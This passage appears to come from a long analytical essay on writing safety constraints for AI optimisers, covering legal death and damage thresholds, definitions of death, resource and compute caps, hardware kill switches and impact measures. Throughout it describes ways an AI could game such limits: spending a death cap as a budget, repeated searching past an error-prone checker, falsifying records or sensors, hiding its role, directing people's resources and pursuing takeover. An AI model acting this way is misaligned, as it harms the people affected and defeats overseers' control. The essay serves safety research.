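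| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm was not achievable with the tools of 2021 | No, but harm must be sudden or impossible to remedy | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe harm", with no number | Model's capability adds to expected harm | No | Security measures and a safety case before release |

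None of these rules has all five parts of a constraint. The state laws have a quantity, a threshold and a loose attribution rule ("materially contribute"), but they don't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and they have no time horizon.

### Why a legal trigger can be rough

The figure of 50 was not precisely calculated. An earlier draft of SB 53 used 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* reported that New York's original bill did too. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage stayed the same. If the two thresholds are meant to be equally serious, the change doubled the implied price of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million. OpenAI's figures imply a price closer to $100 million.

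The exact threshold matters little in a law that uses it to trigger duties. An engineered pandemic would kill far more than 100 people and most chatbot failures kill nobody, so a company's risk assessment will rarely depend on which figure the law uses. If the company misjudges a borderline case, it writes an unnecessary report or omits a required one, and a court can decide later what "materially" meant. Smaller harms aren't permitted either, because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws. A company whose model causes 40 deaths can still face a lawsuit or a prosecution.

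An AI that optimises subject to the same rule is in a very different position. Suppose it chooses a plan $x$ to solve

$$\max_x V(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x) \le 50$$

where $V$ is its success at some task and $N$ is the number of people killed in a single incident. If more dangerous plans are more productive, the AI will choose one with $N(x) = 50$, because it treats the limit as a budget. It can also spend the budget repeatedly. A thousand separate incidents with 50 deaths each would kill 50,000 people without breaking the constraint. Lawmakers had good reason to write "a single incident", since otherwise a widely used model would eventually cross the threshold through unrelated accidents. As part of an optimiser's constraint, the phrase is a loophole. (Slow harms can also stay below every threshold.)

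Searching makes small errors much more serious too. Suppose a checker is meant to reject plans that kill 200 people, but wrongly passes one in every 10,000. A company that submits a single such plan has a 0.01% chance of approval. If an AI tries 100,000 of them and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{100{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

Most of the plans an AI considers would presumably be harmless. But if the lethal ones score better on the task, the AI will pick one whenever the checker fails to reject it.

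Property damage is harder to specify because dollars are not a physical quantity. A burned house has lost a certain amount of timber, but its price depends on what people want and what else they can buy. An AI with influence over markets could reduce the measured damage by pushing down the price of something before destroying it. SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity, so an ordinary fall in share prices does not count as a catastrophe. An optimiser under the same exclusion could wipe out people's pension savings without lowering its score. Designers who want a physical measure would do better to count particular things, such as homes made uninhabitable or days without electricity, and accept that the list will be incomplete.

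### The nuclear safety goals

Engineers have long worked with limits on deaths that are more exact than the AI laws. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, adopted a policy statement with two numerical goals for the risk that a nuclear plant may add:

- For an average person within about a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
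- For the population within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The first goal is roughly 5 in 10 million per year, because an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the goal allows one expected death every 2,000 years. That is too rare to check by counting deaths, so engineers list the ways a reactor can fail, estimate the probability of each step from tests and operating records, and model where the radiation would go. The limit applies to the output of a causal model, and a constraint on an AI would too.

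The precedent is encouraging, but it has two limits. The Commission treated the goals as aims for its regulation and did not require each plant to prove that it met them to get a license. It also left sabotage out, because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Sabotage is the part of nuclear risk that most resembles the AI problem, because a saboteur might look for a failure that the engineers forgot, unlike a faulty pump or valve, and so might an AI that searches for plans that satisfy a constraint.

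It is also unclear what "comparable existing risk" would mean for human extinction. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long humans have survived to estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. A cap at 0.1% of that limit would be about 1 in 87 million per year. Nuclear engineers can estimate small probabilities partly because they have records of many pump and valve failures, but there is no such record of AI systems that nearly caused extinction.

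### A hundred deaths among 62 million

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts deaths worldwide at about 62 million a year, or roughly two per second. At that rate, the world would reach an absolute cap of 100 deaths in about 51 seconds, even with no AI.

One might try to rescue the cap by subtracting the normal number of deaths and limiting the excess. But the normal number varies far too much. Even if every death were an independent event and the underlying risk never changed, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of about

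$$\sqrt{62{,}000{,}000} \approx 7{,}900$$

An AI that killed 100 extra people every year would be undetectable in that noise. Statisticians would need about $(2 \times 7{,}900/100)^2$, or 25,000, years of data for the excess to reach two standard errors. The real variation is much larger, because deaths are not independent. The UN's estimate rose by around ten million between 2019 and 2021, mostly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

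A relative cap like the nuclear one doesn't solve the problem. At 0.1% of existing deaths, it would allow an AI to cause 62,000 deaths a year, which seems far too many, and they would still go unnoticed among deaths from ordinary events. The 2003 European heatwave alone killed about 70,000 people. The data are also incomplete. The World Health Organization estimated in 2021 that four in ten deaths worldwide go unregistered, which would be about 25 million a year, so the UN total is partly a model estimate.

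Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows how much a death toll can depend on the attribution rule. Puerto Rico's official toll was 64 for almost a year. The government then adopted a figure of 2,975, after researchers at George Washington University estimated how many people would have died over the following months without the storm. The two figures differ by a factor of 46, mainly because the first included only deaths that doctors had attributed to the hurricane on death certificates, while the second also included people who died when, for example, power and medical care failed. The researchers' 95% confidence interval was more than 600 deaths wide. Estimates with that much uncertainty would be too imprecise to enforce a limit of 100 deaths.

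The constraint therefore needs a causal model. Let $\omega$ stand for everything the AI doesn't influence, such as the weather. The model runs the same $\omega$ twice, once with the AI's policy $\pi$ and once with the baseline 0, and takes the difference:

$$Q(\omega) = N(\pi, \omega) - N(0, \omega)$$

The same heatwave kills the same people in both runs unless the AI changes the outcome, so nobody has to predict the weather or the total number of deaths. Comparing the runs removes the noise that made counting hopeless, but nobody can observe $Q$, because only one of the runs actually happens. Evidence that the constraint is met has to come from knowledge of how the AI could affect people, which is manageable for a system that controls one factory but much harder for one that advises millions of people. $Q$ also leaves some questions of attribution open. An AI that kills 1,000 people and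 saves 1,000 others has $Q = 0$, and there are several rival formal accounts of what it means to cause a harm.

### Whether "death" can be a physical predicate

To calculate $N$, the model needs a definition of death, either hand-written or learned from examples. Counterexamples to simple hand-written definitions are easy to find. "No blood circulation for ten minutes" describes nearly everyone who has died, but it can also describe living patients during some operations on the aorta, when surgeons cool the body to below 20 °C and stop circulation for up to about half an hour. Most of these patients recover. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most US states have adopted in some form, avoids this mistake by requiring that either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have stopped irreversibly.

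"Irreversible" is an awkward word to put in a physical model because it depends on what anyone could still do for the body, as well as on the body's state. A person whose heart stopped in 1900 was usually beyond help, but a person in the same state today may survive. An AI will therefore change who counts as dead if it invents better methods of resuscitation or prevents such methods from reaching hospitals.

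People also disagree about the brain criterion. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after she lost all detectable brain function. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds, and machines supported her body there until June 2018. For more than four years she was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey. Further measurements of her body would not have settled whether she was dead, because the two states had different rules about which functions count.

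Counting every disputed case as a death stops being conservative once the constraint subtracts a baseline. If the broad definition applies in both runs, someone who would have been on a ventilator in the baseline run already counts as dead, so the AI can kill them without adding to $Q$. If the broad definition applies only to the run with the AI and a narrow one applies to the baseline, an AI that does nothing violates the constraint. For example, if 10,000 people a year are dead under the broad definition but alive under the narrow one, an AI that stays switched off would score $Q = 10{,}000$.

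A better approach is to make a set $\mathcal D$ of definitions and require the AI to satisfy the limit under every one of them separately:

$$\max_{d \in \mathcal D}\big(N_d(\pi, \omega) - N_d(0, \omega)\big) \le c$$

Inaction now scores zero whichever definition is right. If the AI kills someone on a ventilator, that counts as a death under the narrow definition, and if it puts a healthy person into a permanent coma on a ventilator, that counts as a death under a broad enough one. This is the same idea as requiring a guarantee to hold for a whole set of probability distributions. Designers don't have to settle what death is, provided that each way of killing people counts as a death under at least one of the definitions they include.

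The set could also include a learned definition. A neural network might recognise deaths in varied circumstances that no short rule covers, but it would be hard to audit. Its random mistakes would mostly cancel out. With 8.2 billion people, a false-alarm rate of one in a million gives 8,200 false deaths, but most of these would appear in both runs. Mistakes that the AI's own plan brings about are more dangerous. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, chosen by an optimiser, can make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. An AI could likewise arrive at a plan that leaves people in a condition that never appeared in the training data and that the network labels "alive". Hand-written definitions have the same weakness, though people can read them and look for the gap in advance.

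Most of the familiar disputes over definitions hardly matter for large catastrophes. If a pandemic killed a billion people, that would be clear even without an agreed theory of brain death. A definition of death is more likely to fail when an AI can create conditions that its writers did not foresee.

### When the model's categories change

An AI may also come to use a different model of the world from the one its designers used to write the constraint. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of basic things and states in its model. If the agent's goal refers to those states, the goal may no longer be well defined after the agent replaces the model. A constraint can lose its meaning in the same way. For example, a rule about whether "persons" are "alive" or "dead" has no clear meaning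 in a new model that contains only cells, or only particles.

De Blanc's suggestion, for simple models with finitely many states, was to look for a mapping between the old and new states that preserves as much as possible of how actions lead from one state to another. The agent can then translate its goal through the mapping. Applied to deaths, let $D(s)$ be 1 if a person in old state $s$ is dead and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(s \mid s')$ be the probability that the mapping assigns to old state $s$ when the person is in new state $s'$. The translated rule is

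$$D'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, D(s)$$

Different reasonable mappings can give different answers. Suppose it becomes possible to destroy a person's brain while scanning it and run a working copy on a computer, and an AI does this to 1,000 people without asking. The copies answer letters and recognise their friends. A mapping based on behaviour might assign each person a 5% weight of being dead, which gives 50 deaths and stays within a limit of 100. A mapping based on bodies might assign 95%, which gives 950 deaths and exceeds the limit. Philosophers disagree about whether the people survived, and more accurate physics would not settle the question. An AI that chooses its own mapping has an incentive to choose one that permits its plan.

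The guaranteed-safety approach avoids part of this problem because people audit the world model and the AI can't rewrite it. The constraint keeps its meaning while the model is in use, and if operators verify the system again before each renewal, they can revise the definitions then. But a fixed model becomes less accurate as technology changes, and a powerful AI would probably be the main cause of that change. A cautious rule would treat any state with no clear counterpart in the old model as a possible death until people decide otherwise. This would rule out the unrequested brain scans, but it would also delay any new medical treatment that puts patients into an unfamiliar state, even if they had agreed to it and would benefit.

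### Reported deaths and actual deaths

Finally, if the constraint refers to registered deaths, an AI could comply by interfering with the records, for example by disabling the registry. The obvious fix is to define $N$ over the bodies in the world model rather than the records. A plan that kills 10,000 people and hides their death certificates then still counts as 10,000 deaths.

A learned definition of death can have the same problem. Training a network to recognise deaths requires labelled examples, and the labels will mostly come from records. In data that nobody has falsified, "this person died" and "an official recorded this person's death" nearly always agree, so the training can't determine which of the two the network has learned. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the general problem in 2021, using the example of an AI that guards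 a diamond in a vault. A network trained to report whether the diamond is safe may instead learn to predict whether a person watching the camera would think so. The two answers differ only when someone tampers with the camera, and by then it is too late to correct the training.

Tampering also undermines the checks that operators make once a system is running. Operators are supposed to switch to a backup when observations contradict the world model, but falsified observations won't contradict it. Using many independent sources helps because falsifying all of them is harder than falsifying one registry, although an AI with access to most of the world's communications might manage it. Under the European Commission code, for example, companies look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers, incident databases and user reports.

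Designers could also forbid the tampering itself. In the AGORA text of SB 53, for example, a developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside tests designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has died. For an AI with a limit on deaths, a ban on altering death records would be easier to check than the limit itself, because engineers can list the databases and control who may write to them. It would be much harder to write a ban that also covers persuading a government to stop paying the people who keep the records.

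## Limiting energy, matter, compute and reach

A cap on deaths is hard to check because it requires a model of how an AI's actions affect people everywhere. Some researchers would also limit what an AI can use or acquire, such as electricity, raw materials, computing power ("compute") or access to places. These limits look much easier to enforce. An engineer can measure electricity use with a meter, without defining death or estimating what would have happened if the AI had stayed switched off.

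### Small goals and unlimited resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that giving an AI a small goal doesn't keep its resource use small. If so, its resources may need limits of their own. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that its memory of making them is accurate. Checking again would make success slightly more likely, as would more computers to check with and stronger defences around the paperclips, so the AI has a reason to keep using resources. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, which *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at people's expense.

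Let $r$ be the resources that the AI spends on checking, and $\epsilon(r)$ the remaining probability that it has failed. If the AI scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected score is

$$1 - \epsilon(r)$$

As long as more checking reduces $\epsilon$ a little and never brings it to zero, no amount of checking is enough.

An earlier version of the argument, by Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, has a goal of only 32 paperclips and includes an important condition: the extra resources must have no relevant cost to the AI. If each unit costs $\lambda$, the AI maximises

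$$1 - \epsilon(r) - \lambda r$$

and stops when another unit would reduce the probability of failure by less than $\lambda$. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% doubt and $\lambda$ is one billionth. If each unit of checking divides the doubt by ten, the AI stops after seven units. If the doubt shrinks much more slowly, as $0.01/(1+r)$, it stops after about 3,200. Even a tiny price therefore makes a big difference, but the designers have to put one on every kind of resource. An AI that pays for electricity and gets land for free has a reason to take land.

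A deadline also helps, since an AI that must finish by midnight gains nothing from checking its work the next morning, although it may still acquire many resources before then. Davidad's cap on the probability of success helps too, because it leaves the AI with no reason to go from 98% to 99%. All of these remedies change what the AI gains from having resources, so they work only if its designers give it the goal they intended. A hard limit on resources would apply whatever goal the AI ended up with.

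### Building the limits in

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made resource limits the first stage of a longer plan. His slides, *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), list properties engineers should prove about a program: it runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways. Any computation the program starts must obey the same limits. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he expected these properties to counteract much of a goal-directed system's tendency to gather resources, because the system would have no way to gain more.

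Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared developing AI in stages, starting with limited systems, to building a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so ancient builders laid the stones on a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. The first limited systems would help people model human values and prove the safety of more powerful, less limited successors. The comparison is less helpful for the last stage, because builders can see whether an arch stands, but people can trust an AI without resource limits only if they have some other specification of what it must not do. The limits give people time to write that specification.

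Omohundro also worried that an AI with a reason to break its limits would look for conditions in which the proof's model of the device is wrong. He therefore wanted both a proof and a goal that favours obeying the limits. The goal alone isn't enough, because the AI would interpret the limits through its own model of the world, which may differ from its designers'.

Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the idea from programs to machines. Provably compliant hardware is hardware that provably meets a formal specification. One of their examples is a computer chip that refuses to run any program that doesn't come with a proof of its own safety. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People then need to understand only the specification and the checker, which can be very short (one existing proof checker has about 300 lines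 of code). Several of their suggested uses are resource limits:

| Limit | How it would work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The hardware has its own clock and won't run the program after a set date | Effects that continue after the date |
| Geofence | The hardware measures its location and runs only in permitted places | Where the program's messages go |
| Throttle | The hardware needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could issue | What the program does with the computation it gets |
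| Kill switch | The tokens expire quickly, so their issuer can stop every system that depends on them | Anything the systems do before the tokens run out |

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the kill switch to laboratory bacteria that need a rare chemical and die if they escape.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so either no reachable state breaks a given rule, in which case a proof exists, or some sequence of steps leads to a violation, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is correct for the mathematical model of a chip, but a real chip also heats up, ages and sits in a room with other equipment, and the model may omit something that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors, tamper detection and bounds on modelling error among the unsolved problems. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2023,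 so these physical problems are now probably harder than finding the proofs.

Omohundro thought the most anyone should hope for from a physical device is a strict bound on its probability of failure, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory. Engineers usually reduce that probability by duplicating parts. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two parts each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$ and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. But an AI looking for a way past the limit might cause both failures at once, in which case they aren't independent and the $1/n^2$ bound doesn't apply.

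### Speed, force and circuit breakers

Physical limits are more straightforward for robots. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware that bounds a robot's speed, force and operational reach whatever its software does. Part of the motivation is a theorem that no finite specification can completely capture an ambiguous concept like harm. Young compares the hardware to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high. The proposal is still a concept, and engineers would have to work out which limits they can physically verify on existing robots.

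The physics is encouraging. A moving part with mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

so a 20 kg robot arm carries 250 joules at 5 metres per second and only 2.5 joules at half a metre per second. Cutting the speed by a factor of ten cuts the energy of a collision by a factor of a hundred.

The circuit breaker also shows how a limit on the wrong quantity can fail to prevent harm. A typical household breaker allows 15 or 16 amps, but a tenth of an amp through the chest can kill. The breaker is designed to keep wires from overheating. To protect people, electricians install a different device, which compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back and cuts the power when the difference reaches a set threshold, which is a few hundredths of an amp or less. That difference tracks electrocution much more closely than total current does. For a robot, speed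 and force track injuries from collisions well, but they have little to do with the harm from slowly closing the wrong valve.

### Caps on compute

For AI systems without bodies, the most developed proposals limit compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA that Dalrymple and Ammann co-wrote, proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a company trained a model with less than a given amount of compute, without revealing anything else about the training. It could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run at a compute threshold or requiring a valid licence for large computations. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable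 the chip. The chip could also stop working unless it received a software update about every three months, so that the rules could be revised as AI changes.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining similar caps with chip tracking and export controls to create a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. It describes compute as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. People can measure compute before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

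A compute cap needs a time horizon as much as a cap on deaths does. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention $10^{20}$ operations per second for a cluster of chips and $10^{25}$ operations for a training run as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster that runs at full speed at the first limit reaches the second in

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{20}} = 100{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 28 hours. Limiting the speed alone would therefore do little to limit the total over a year.

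### Whether a cap would prevent a takeover

The main argument for capping an AI's resources to protect against existential catastrophe is that an AI needs resources to take over the world and people can meter those resources, so a low enough cap would make a takeover impossible.

A cap at $R$ is low enough to prevent a takeover only if $R < R^*$, where $R^*$ is the smallest amount of resources with which some AI could take over. Nobody knows $R^*$. Bostrom showed that more resources help an AI with almost any goal, but not how few would be enough for a takeover. Physics doesn't provide a reassuring minimum either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a data centre with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips consumes 10 megawatts, enough to power 500,000 brains. AI chips may need much more energy than a brain for the same thinking, but no known law of nature requires this.

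Energy is a poor guide to harm. A large nuclear power station supplies about a billion joules every second and normally hurts nobody, while sending a false missile warning takes roughly one joule. In January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false ballistic missile alert, and the correction took 38 minutes to arrive. If a similar message convinced a nuclear-armed government that it was under attack, it could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. An energy cap that allows the power station to run for one second would also allow a billion such messages, and a cap strict enough to block a single message would prevent the AI from charging a phone, which takes around 50,000 joules.

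A small energy input can cause great destruction because most of the destructive energy is already stored in the world, and a signal can release it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a report that the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years, though the code was only one of several safeguards. Typing eight digits takes perhaps a hundredth of a joule. A 300-kiloton warhead releases about $10^{15}$ joules, or $10^{17}$ times as much. Limiting matter has the same problem. All the virus particles in an infected person weigh far less than a gram, and one infected person can start a pandemic.

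To count all the energy that the AI's actions release anywhere, including in other people's weapons, designers would need a causal model of officials, soldiers and missiles. The resource limit was supposed to avoid the need for such a model. Reducing the energy released can also cause harm. For example, an AI that shuts down a power station in midwinter may kill people who lose their heating.

Limiting the dangerous equipment itself is a more promising response. Tegmark and Omohundro would start by securing nuclear weapons and biological laboratories against AI, and they describe how compliant hardware could interrupt a bioterrorist attack at several points, including the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones. This approach avoids having to estimate how much energy an AI may safely have, but people would have to find and secure every important store of destructive power in advance,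 including any that an AI invents.

### Resources in other hands

The argument also assumes that people can tell which resources are the AI's. Omohundro's rule that any computation the program starts must obey the same limits covers copies and helper programs, but not people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AI will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and a person who follows an AI's instructions can use their own money, car and office keys to do so.

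Suppose the AI itself uses resources $R_0$, each person or firm $i$ has resources $R_i$, and a share $a_i$ of these goes where the AI directs. The AI's effective resources are

$$R = R_0 + \sum_i a_i R_i$$

An AI that runs on 1 megawatt might advise 1,000 firms that each use 100 megawatts. If it directs none of the firms' power, $R$ is 1 megawatt. If it directs 1%, $R$ is 1,001 megawatts. Electricity meters can measure the AI's own use, $R_0$, and each firm's use, $R_i$, but no instrument can measure $a_i$, the share of a firm's use that the AI directs, because it depends on why people do what they do.

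Designers could set every $a_i$ to 0 and count only what the AI controls directly, but this would leave out the resources of a company whose managers do whatever the AI recommends. Setting $a_i$ to 1 for anyone who takes the AI's advice would be far too strict, because a popular chatbot would quickly exceed any sensible cap. A compromise might count resources that the AI can direct without approval from someone able to refuse. That seems roughly right, but deciding whether someone is able to refuse requires a judgement about pressure, dependence and understanding rather than a physical measurement.

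An AI may also conceal its role. Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that liability law will become obsolete partly because powerful AI will be able to hide where it came from. A cap on each AI's resources has the same weakness, since the authorities can't add up the holdings of a system they can't identify. The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, is a partial remedy because it gives a program access only to what its task requires. An AI without a bank account, a signing key or permission to hire anyone can still persuade people, though it will have less to offer them. Tegmark and Omohundro leave open whether engineers can turn this principle into a formal specification for hardware.

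### Metering compute in practice

Compute is easier to meter than influence, partly because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even under a low limit. Authorities can switch off a monitored facility as a last resort and halt production at the few factories that make the chips.

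Finding undeclared chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. They conclude that authorities could find most undeclared facilities with capacity equivalent to at least 10,000 H100 chips, unless someone deliberately hides them, and that finding smaller ones quickly gets harder. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and legal obstacles, commercial pressure or distrust between states could stop enforcement before technical limits do.

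The proposals also differ on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is $10^{26}$, so the strictest limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and the two most permissive are ten times higher than it. One would expect a range this wide if nobody knows $R^*$.

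Better algorithms make the problem worse over time. If a capability needs $C_0$ operations today and better algorithms halve that requirement every $h$ months, then after $t$ months it needs

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that $h$ was about 8 months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At 8 months, the compute requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months, and a capability that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ after four years. Their data ended in 2023. AI systems now do part of the research that improves algorithms, so progress may have sped up since then.

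As algorithms improve, a regulator must keep lowering the cap to block the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, and lower it when a new model matches an older one with less compute. But a lower cap covers more facilities, including smaller ones that are harder for authorities to find, so each reduction brings the cap closer to the level at which enforcement fails. The cap may still delay that capability by several years, depending on how much margin it starts with.

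Even perfect metering wouldn't show what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips that search for security flaws in software. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. They also expect their devices to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development, because some actors will always have access to other chips.

Monitoring compute also carries political risks. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling chips could be abused, and would require several major states to approve each rule. Omohundro similarly worried that detecting dangerous systems early may take pervasive surveillance. He hoped AI could watch for precisely specified dangers and provably keep everything else private.

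### The dangers that a cap reduces

A resource cap helps most against dangers that grow with the resource. Bostrom's paperclip maker is the clearest case. If the AI can't obtain more than a fixed amount of energy, material and computing hardware, it can't turn the planet into equipment for checking its paperclip count, however much it would gain. The exact threshold hardly matters here, because one factory is so much smaller than the whole Earth. The AI might still try to get people to gather resources for it, but a project of that size would be easy to notice.

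Compute caps can also slow the arrival of systems more capable than anyone knows how to control, since companies have so far built their most capable models with very large training runs. The delay is temporary, for the reasons above, but people could use it to improve the other constraints. For a model that already exists, a cap on the chips it can use limits how many copies run at once and how fast they run, which gives human overseers more time to notice a problem and cut the power.

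Less obviously, a compute cap reduces the chance that an AI finds a loophole in the other constraints. The earlier checker, which wrongly passes one lethal plan in 10,000, would almost certainly approve at least one of 100,000 such plans. If the cap leaves the AI enough compute to try only 1,000, the probability falls to

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

This is still far too high for a plan that could kill many people, but it means a better checker might be good enough. With one error per million, the probability would be about 0.1%. The benefit is smaller if the AI can predict which plans the checker will wrongly pass, because then it needs far fewer attempts.

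## Measuring all physical change

Caps on deaths, energy or compute cover only the quantities they name, and a capable AI can look for a disaster that leaves those quantities alone. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit change of every kind, so that nobody has to list the bad outcomes in advance. They use an impact measure, which is a number for how much an AI changes the world relative to a baseline, whether the change is good or bad. An AI that makes paperclips would then lose points for everything else it altered, including things its designers never thought about. (The choice of baseline is a hard question in its own right. Most of the measures below compare the world with one in which the AI does nothing or stays off.)

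### Counting variables and moving particles

The simplest measure is the number of variables that an action affects. It works in a crude model of a robot in a room, where carrying a cup across a table changes the cup's position and little else. In real physics it fails completely. Even switching a transistor moves electrons, and their tiny influence on other particles spreads outwards at up to the speed of light. Every action therefore affects the same enormous number of variables, $n$. Suppose the AI maximises

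$$u(a) - \mu n$$

where $u(a)$ is how well action $a$ does the task and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. The second term is the same for every action, so the AI chooses exactly what it would have chosen with no penalty at all.

This failure might also appear late. An AI with a crude model of the world could behave cautiously throughout testing, then learn better physics and find that all its options carry the same penalty. By then it might be too capable for its operators to stop.

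A better measure would depend on the size of each change. One candidate adds up how far the AI displaces every particle:

$$D = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\big|x_i - x_i^0\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of particle $i$ after the AI acts, and $x_i^0$ is where it would have been otherwise. The problem is that the atmosphere is chaotic and amplifies small disturbances, so a butterfly's wingbeat can change which storms form some weeks later. After that, nearly every air molecule on Earth is in a different place than it would have been. If an AI deliberately creates a hurricane, the molecules are displaced no more than they are after the wingbeat. The atmosphere weighs about $5 \times 10^{18}$ kg, roughly ten million times as much as all living people. An AI that will disturb the air anyway would therefore add almost nothing to the measured change by creating a hurricane, or by moving every human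 body on the planet.

### Counting only foreseeable change

The usual repair is to count only the changes that the AI can predict. In the formula, this means comparing average positions:

$$D' = \sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{E}[x_i] - \mathbb{E}[x_i^0]\,\big|$$

Nobody can predict which way a wingbeat will eventually push a given molecule, so its average position is about the same with and without the butterfly. A hurricane that the AI steers towards a city does shift the averages. (Averages can hide some changes, since a gas that spreads evenly in all directions has the same average position as before. It is safer to compare whole probability distributions.)

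This matches common sense in some cases. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The result matters a great deal, but many small things could have swung the election, so Armstrong and Levinstein don't want the breakfast to count as high impact.

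It is much less reasonable to ignore an effect because nobody can tell whom it will hurt. Suppose an AI adds a chemical to the water supply of a million people, killing 1,000 of them at random. Each person's chance of dying rises by 0.1 percentage points. A measure based on the largest change in any one person's chance of dying gives the poisoning a score of 0.001 and fatally shooting one person a score of 1. Adding up the changes over everyone gives 1,000 for the poisoning and 1 for the shooting. This correctly ranks the poisoning as worse, but only because the designers chose to count people. If unpredictable effects carry no penalty, an AI also has a reason not to find out where a chemical will drift.

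Foreseeable changes can also be physically enormous but unimportant. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, repeats Armstrong's argument about an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth. This will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years, and the AI can estimate the size of the shift. The Earth has more than ten trillion times the mass of all the people on it, so human extinction would barely affect a measure in kilograms and metres. Designers could count changes to people more heavily than changes to rock, but the measure would then depend on a judgement about what matters.

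### Armstrong and Levinstein's measure

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to solve these problems by describing the world with a very large number of varied measurements. Their AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is its score on the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty matters. The task score has an upper limit that is fairly easy to get close to, so the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge gain.

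The baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. This world is a real possibility because the start signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of interruption, for instance where it passes through an unstable gas. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't.

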